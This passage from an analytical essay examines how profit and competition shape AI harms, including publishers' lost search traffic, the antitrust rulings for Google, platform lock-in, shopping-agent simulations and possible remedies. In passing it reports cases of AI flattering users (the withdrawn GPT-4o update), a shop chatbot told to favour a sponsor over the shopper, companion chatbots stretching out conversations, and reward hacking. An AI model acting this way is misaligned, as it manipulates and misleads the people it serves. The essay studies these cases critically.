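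Google has begun a pilot that pays about 100 publishers for their contributions to AI Overviews and its other AI products, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). Even very small payments can keep a story from losing money. The local paper, for example, would break even on its water investigation if Google paid it a fifth of a cent for each of the 500,000 searches.

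The newspaper is in a poor position to ask for that money. It can block OpenAI's software and lose few readers, so OpenAI has to offer something for access. If it blocked Google's software entirely, it would disappear from search and lose the €2,000 that its remaining visitors bring in. Penske also alleged that Google kept using its articles for AI in search even where publishers had opted out of AI training. The profit motive helps explain why Google, with its market power, has so far paid for so little of what it uses. It doesn't explain the lost visits, because a charity that answered questions from news stories would take the same readers.

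### The lawsuits against Google

Publishers have argued in US courts that this imbalance breaks competition law. In 2026 they lost twice before Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google in 2024 in a separate case over its dominance of search.

Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, which own local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi, filed the first suit. Mehta dismissed it on 20 March. He found that the publishers had no standing to sue and had not plausibly claimed that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

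The publishers had also accused Google of tying, which means refusing to sell customers one product unless they buy another. Press Gazette reports that Mehta saw a different arrangement, in which Google provided one product on condition that publishers supplied another. "Coercive or not, this is simply not a tying arrangement," he wrote. He also accepted Google's argument that AI Overviews are not a separate product from its search engine.

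On 30 September Mehta dismissed the suits brought by Penske and the study-help company Chegg. The companies argued that Google had made them choose between supplying content for its AI features for free and becoming less visible in search. Mehta wrote that their claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, explains that the claims rested on publishers' "expectation" that Google would send them readers in return for their pages, not on any agreement or promise from Google.

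Mehta acknowledged the financial pressure on publishers but said that antitrust law could not take the place of legislation, PYMNTS reports. He rejected these legal theories before any trial, so neither ruling settles whether AI Overviews reduce publishers' visits or income, or whether they harm journalism.

Publishers can also seek payment through copyright law. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. A victory would help publishers charge for the use of their text, but a company could still have its chatbot restate the facts in different words.

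European regulators have more room to act. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI products on unfair terms. By April 2026 regulators in Europe were considering opt-outs, according to The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026). A useful opt-out would let the local paper stay in ordinary search results while keeping its articles out of the summaries. The paper might still lose visits, because if another site had rewritten its water story, Google could summarise that version. An opt-out would be worth most to publishers whose facts appear nowhere else, or to a large group that withdrew together.

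## Whether competition helps, and which harms companies fix

News publishers could bargain harder if a second search engine sent them as many readers as Google does. In the layoff model, however, adding competitors made excessive automation worse. So critics who think profit shapes AI harms still disagree about whether more competition would help.

### Locked-in users

Doctorow (2024) argues in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* that a mature platform leaves its users and business customers just enough value to keep them from going elsewhere. The harder it is to switch, the less value the platform has to provide. Suppose Lena's photo app is worth €10 a month to her, and an equally good rival opens. If she moved, she would lose contacts worth €6 a month to her, so she stays as long as her current app is worth more than €4. The company can therefore add advertisements and bury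 her friends' posts until the app is worth just over €4 a month to her.

More rivals of the same quality would not help her. But if a law let her keep messaging her old friends from a new app, a requirement regulators call interoperability, the cost of moving might fall to €1. Her current app would then have to leave her with at least €9.

Platforms can also adjust prices and rankings from moment to moment for each user, which Doctorow calls "twiddling". In *'Enshittification' Is Coming for Absolutely Everything*, he says that executives were no better in the past, but that competition, regulation, users' workarounds and the bargaining power of staff held them back.

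He blames the change largely on weak enforcement of competition law. In one of his examples, summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *Why Does Everything Online Suck Now?*, Uber sold rides below cost for 13 years, losing $31 billion, until all its competitors had left the market. This overstates the result, since Lyft still competes with Uber. He also argues that a handful of companies can influence regulators more easily than a hundred can, which doesn't depend on the Uber example.

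The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato have developed a similar theory. Their paper *Algorithmic attention rents* argues that growing platforms earn economic rents, or income above what a competitive market would pay, by controlling users' attention. People keep clicking the top results out of habit, even after paid results have replaced the best ones. Another of their papers, *Amazon’s Algorithmic Rents*, calls a platform dominant if it can disregard much of what it knows about the products and still profit.

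According to The Conversation, Amazon's online sales at the end of 2023 were 9% higher than a year earlier, its revenue from services to independent sellers was 20% higher and its advertising revenue was 27% higher. These figures suggest that Amazon was taking a growing share of its sellers' income. Amazon replied that independent sellers' sales were growing faster than its own, which would increase its fee revenue even if its rates stayed the same. A better measure would be the amount sellers pay in fees and advertising per €100 of sales.

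High profits alone are little evidence of whether a company benefits society. O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* distinguishes rents that encourage innovation and benefit society from those that mainly reward the powerful.

### Races and reputations

Many people inside AI companies worry about too much rivalry. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down together. Insiders know what pressure they are under, but companies can also easily blame rivalry for decisions they would have made anyway.

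Defenders of competition reply that companies that commit abuses lose customers and damage their reputations. Their best evidence is OpenAI's quick withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and the experiment in which an online retailer's personalised rankings seemed to benefit shoppers. Both companies had reason to fear losing dissatisfied customers.

Both sides can be right about different flaws. Suppose a company finds a flaw in a new chatbot shortly before launch. Repairing it would take three months, and leaving it unrepaired would cost other people €60 million. The table gives invented figures for the company's own costs.

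| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of releasing the flawed version | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | €10 million | €25 million | Repairs it first |
| A rival is about to launch, and customers won't notice the flaw | €40 million | €25 million | Releases it |
| A rival is about to launch, and customers will notice the flaw | €40 million | €50 million | Repairs it first |

A company with a rival loses more by waiting, because the rival can win customers in the meantime. It also loses more from a visible flaw, because unhappy customers can switch.

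The three views make different predictions about a new competitor:

| View | What a new competitor should change | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in lets companies exploit users | Fewer advertisements, lower fees and better results, but mainly where users can move easily | Easier switching brings no improvement |
| Rivalry makes companies cut corners | Shorter testing, earlier releases and bolder claims | Companies test for just as long after a rival arrives |
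| Choice and reputation punish abuse | Less abuse, especially of kinds that customers notice | Customers can see the abuse and leave, but it continues |

Researchers could test these predictions where a rival service launches at different times in different countries. They would compare the established company's advertising, prices and faults in countries the rival had entered with those in countries it had not. How long companies test a model before release is harder to compare, because they usually release it in many countries at once.

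### A platform and its sellers against a shopping agent

Competition among sellers may not protect a shopper whose AI agent chooses for her. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a shop with one platform, six sellers and one agent. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments instead of quality. It also awards badges and can add a decoy, a product that makes another look better. Sellers choose how much to pay for prominence and how much to tailor their descriptions to the agent.

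The agent gives each product a score:

U = 0.15q − 0.30p + B

Here q is quality, p is price and B is the total effect of the agent's biases. The agent's chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Without biases, the agent would choose the best only about 6% more often than the worst. First place in the list adds 1.30 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds by 3.7 compared with fourth place.

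Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers learn by trial and error which choices earn them the most. They never communicate. The table shows the shopper's average gain, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Shopper's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27% |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +10% |
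| Both | 0.191 | −37% |

Sellers' tactics help the shopper as long as the platform ranks products by quality, partly because persuasive descriptions work best near the top of the list, where the good products are. If the platform sells the top places, the seller of a poor product can buy one. The worst seller's share of purchases then rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

Affonso also fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. The sellers' tactics helped the shopper when payments made up 67% or less of the ranking, but reduced her gain by 69% when payments alone determined it. The simulation did not test shares between 67% and 100%, so it does not show where the harm begins. A platform that ranks by payment alone fits the definition of dominance in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, because it ignores what it knows about quality and still profits.

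Adding sellers does not reliably help or hurt the shopper. When both sides learned, the shopper's loss was 17% with four sellers, 37% with six and 20% with 36. Affonso emphasises that the harm that arises only when both sides learn grew from 7 percentage points with four sellers to 27 with 36. But the shopper cares about the total loss, which was much smaller with 36 sellers than with six.

The extra harm from joint learning depends heavily on how little weight the agent gives to quality. Tripling that weight and evening out the agent's biases roughly halved the extra harm, and using an unbiased agent almost eliminated it. The simulated platform earns money only from sellers' payments, and shoppers can't leave it. The simulation therefore shows what such a platform would learn to do when it can't lose shoppers, but not whether a rival platform would restrain it.

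Competition law would struggle with this harm because it mainly forbids agreements. The platform and the sellers have made no agreement, but each gains from exploiting the same weakness.

### An honest assistant that can still mislead

The agent in that simulation is easy to exploit. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) assumes an AI that knows exactly what each shopper values and ignores the platform's commission. The market has a premium, a middle and a basic product. The platform hosts two of them, and the AI can also find the third elsewhere.

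One paper compares an assistant, which shows the shopper the two best products for her, with an agent, which picks the best one and asks her to approve it. A shopper who compares two products gives too much weight to whatever stands out. If their prices differ proportionally more than their quality does, she focuses on price and undervalues quality.

Suppose Ines is buying headphones, and she counts only half of what quality is worth to her when price stands out. These prices are invented:

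| Headphones | Worth to Ines | Price before AI | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | €100 | €45 | €40 |
| Middle | €70 | Not on the platform | €23 |
| Basic | €20 | €8 | €7 |

Before AI, she compares premium with basic. Premium seems worth €5 more than its price (€50 − €45), and basic €2 more (€10 − €8). She buys premium and actually gains €55. The assistant then correctly shows her premium and middle as her two best options. Premium now seems worth €10 more than its price (€50 − €40), but middle seems worth €12 more (€35 − €23). She buys middle and gains only €47, even though the assistant also showed her premium at a lower price than before.

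Guo and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox". It affects only some shoppers, and shoppers as a group can still be better off. An agent would have bought Ines the premium pair. But sellers of better products may charge more when agents choose, because agents take full account of quality.

A new competitor can even raise prices. Suppose the platform hosts a premium and a middle product, and the assistant brings in a basic one from outside. The seller of the middle product must charge everyone the same price. It could charge €50 and sell to 30 keen buyers, earning €1,500, or charge €30 and also sell to 15 bargain hunters, earning €1,350. It therefore charges €50, and the bargain hunters buy the basic product. The premium seller now faces a more expensive rival, so it can charge more too. If the platform had hosted the premium and basic products instead, the arrival of the middle product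 would have lowered both prices.

Guo and colleagues' model is theoretical and uses no sales data. It assumes a single platform and products that cost nothing to make. A retailer could test the model's price predictions by opening its assistant to outside sellers in some product categories before others. If prices rose only where the new product was cheap and basic, that would support the model.

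### Which harms companies repaired

The cases below differ in who suffered, whether those people paid the company, whether they could see the harm and whether anybody could sue over it.

| Harm | Who suffered | Paid the company? | Visible to them? | Legal pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | ChatGPT users | Some did | Yes | None known | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
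| Instacart's price tests | Shoppers | Yes | Only by comparing screens | FTC inquiry | Instacart ended them days after the inquiry began |
| Scam advertisements | Meta's users | No | Often after losing money | Lawsuits, which Section 230 may block | Meta made partial repairs over several years |
| Features that keep teenagers on Instagram | Minors | No | Partly | Lawsuits over design | Meta agreed to limits during a trial |
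| Rent advice based on rivals' data | Tenants | No | No | Justice Department lawsuit | RealPage agreed to stop |
| Lost visits to news sites | Publishers | Not for search | Yes | Two failed challenges | Google began a pilot that pays about 100 publishers |

The fault fixed most quickly was one that customers could see for themselves. RealPage changed course on rents, and Meta on teenagers, only under pressure from the courts. Publishers can see their losses and complain loudly, but they have little leverage over Google and have so far lost in court. Visibility seems to help mainly when the people who see the harm can do something about it.

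Six cases are too few to separate these causes. OpenAI only had to restore an old model, whereas Meta would have had to verify every advertiser. The table also leaves out harms that companies fixed before anyone outside noticed, so it probably makes the companies look worse than they are.

### Repairs that companies had little reason to make

Meta stopped counting Facebook's angry-face reaction a year before the internal documents became public, even though users had not been leaving because of it. This looks like an exception to the idea that companies first fix the harms that cost them money, but Meta was facing wide criticism over misinformation before an election, and the change did not reduce activity on Facebook.

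Meta gave up the income from the advertisements it removed in its campaign against scams from China. This is evidence that companies sometimes give up income to reduce harm, although the campaign did not last.

AI developers provide smaller examples. OpenAI's service blocked an attempt to train a model on the election data from "Moloch's Bargain", although OpenAI would have earned a fee. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks, whose victims mostly had no connection to the company. Both companies also want a reputation for being careful, so self-interest may have played a part. Anthropic's pledge to keep advertisements out of Claude didn't fix an existing harm, because Claude had no advertisements.

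These examples show that companies sometimes fix harms that don't cost them money. They are still consistent with the prediction that companies take longer to fix harms to others, particularly when the fix is expensive.

### What corporate laboratories study

A company can't fix a harm it hasn't looked for. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined what five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI and used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and faults, such as "persuasive", "hospital" or "misinformation".

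Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with the high-risk subjects, compared with 6% of the universities', when credit for joint papers is divided by each institution's share of the authors. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies concentrate on testing and adjusting models before release and neglect what happens when people use them. They found no paper from either group on addiction to AI or relationships with it.

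The results by subject are more revealing than the totals. The table shows the number of papers, with the share of each group's output in brackets.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
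| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies devoted twice as much of their attention to accuracy as universities did, but only about a third as much to misinformation. This fits the claim that companies look first for faults that cost them money, since a paying customer soon notices a chatbot that writes faulty code, while misinformation often harms people who are not the company's customers. But companies and universities gave the same tiny share of their attention to persuasion, flattery and addictive features, the subjects closest to manipulation, so profit alone cannot explain why universities neglected them too.

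Universities may neglect these subjects because they lack data. Companies hold the records of how people use their chatbots, and those records could expose them to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to money and partly to the priorities of AI safety researchers, many of whom worry more about future catastrophes than about everyday harm.

The method counts only publications, so it would miss any research that companies did not publish. The search terms left out "manipulation" and "companion", and the researchers counted "reward-hacking" as a behavioural subject, although the term often refers to a model cheating on its training task. They did not collect papers from Meta's own website. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall than universities did (16% compared with 12%).

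The study ends a month before the GPT-4o update. Some corporate researchers, including the mostly Google team that studied exaggeration among AI sellers, have since taken up the neglected subjects. Repeating the count could show whether the change extends beyond a few papers.

### When rivals agree to slow down

If a race makes companies release flawed products, they could agree to wait. In the example of the flawed chatbot, waiting costs each company only €10 million if its rival waits too, so both would make the repair. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

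On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in federal court in California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies coordinated a slowdown, mainly on 12 September. That day Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and say that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

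They object to replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation. An agreement may be hard to prove, because several public statements of support do not amount to a commitment to delay particular products.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies did not need to wait for one. Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

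Officials distrust the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both safety rules and permission to jointly limit development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, which is much more than Amodei asked for in his essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

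In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that banning competitive bids protected public safety.

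Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for all their joint safety work. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave room for it. For example, the Justice Department can say in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The content of the agreement also matters. Rivals that share a test for dangerous flaws can each still launch as soon as their own model passes, but if they agree on a launch date, customers lose the benefit of competition even when every model is safe.

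Joint promises can also fail to address the pace of development. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. An auditor could uncover a flaw that a company would prefer to ignore, but none of these steps reduces what a company loses by waiting while a rival launches.

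### Comparing remedies

A law that binds every company removes much of the advantage of cutting corners, without companies having to agree among themselves. The table compares five kinds of law on three of the harms.

| Remedy | Scam advertisements | A shop's chatbot told to sell | Lost visits to news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Useful if Section 230 does not block it | Weak when each loss is small and hidden | Publishers' competition claims have failed so far |
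| Ban | Could forbid advertisements from unverified sellers | Could forbid hidden sales instructions | Could forbid AI summaries without consent |
| Disclosure | Helps investigators more than victims | Labels do little, but published instructions might do more | Measures the loss without replacing the income |
| Tax on digital advertising | Reduces the profit from every advertisement, honest or not | Does not affect sales commissions | Could pay for reporting |
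| Duty of loyalty | Protects users | Forbids favouring the sponsor over the shopper | Does not protect publishers |

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does. If the company with the flawed chatbot had to pay the €60 million that other people lose, releasing it would cost €85 million. Waiting would cost €40 million, so the company would make the repair even with a rival about to launch. But if victims won only one case in five, the company would expect to pay them €12 million, and releasing the chatbot would cost €37 million, less than waiting. Meta's staff similarly compared possible fines with the revenue from risky advertisements. The 2026 verdicts over social media suggest that juries can increase the expected cost, although appeals and settlements may reduce it.

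Bans give companies a clear rule and do not require each victim to prove a loss. They work best on practices an inspector can recognise. Taiwan's requirement to verify advertisers met that condition, though part of the harm moved to other countries. A general ban on manipulation is harder to enforce, and the EU's ban covers only significant harm.

The sales experiments suggest that disclosure labels hardly change what shoppers buy, but researchers and courts could do much more with companies' internal data. O'Reilly and colleagues want platforms to publish the measures they use to allocate users' attention. Strauss and colleagues propose secure access to records of how AI systems behave in use, with limited samples for academics, more for auditors and full legal powers for regulators. They expect companies would need some protection from lawsuits in return. If that protection were too broad,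 it would weaken liability, so lawmakers would have to decide how much liability to give up for disclosure.

A tax on digital advertising can make subscriptions more profitable than advertising. Suppose a chatbot company can earn €12 a year from each user through advertising or an average of €10 through subscriptions. A 25% tax on advertising revenue would reduce the €12 to €9, whereas a tax on profits would leave advertising ahead. But a company that still showed advertisements would keep 75 cents of each extra euro of advertising revenue, so it would still gain from holding people's attention. The tax would also fall on ordinary advertisements, which barely bothered users in the Facebook experiment, and some people who cannot afford a subscription could lose a free service.

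A duty of loyalty would require a company to put its users' interests before its own, as a lawyer must for a client. Hartzog and another law professor, Neil Richards, have proposed one for companies that hold people's data. It could cover techniques that no lawmaker has thought of, including a companion chatbot's message that it has one more thing to say. Courts would have to decide what users' interests are, which is hard when someone enjoys a conversation that keeps them awake. The duty would also not protect a dismissed worker or a local newspaper, because neither is the company's user.
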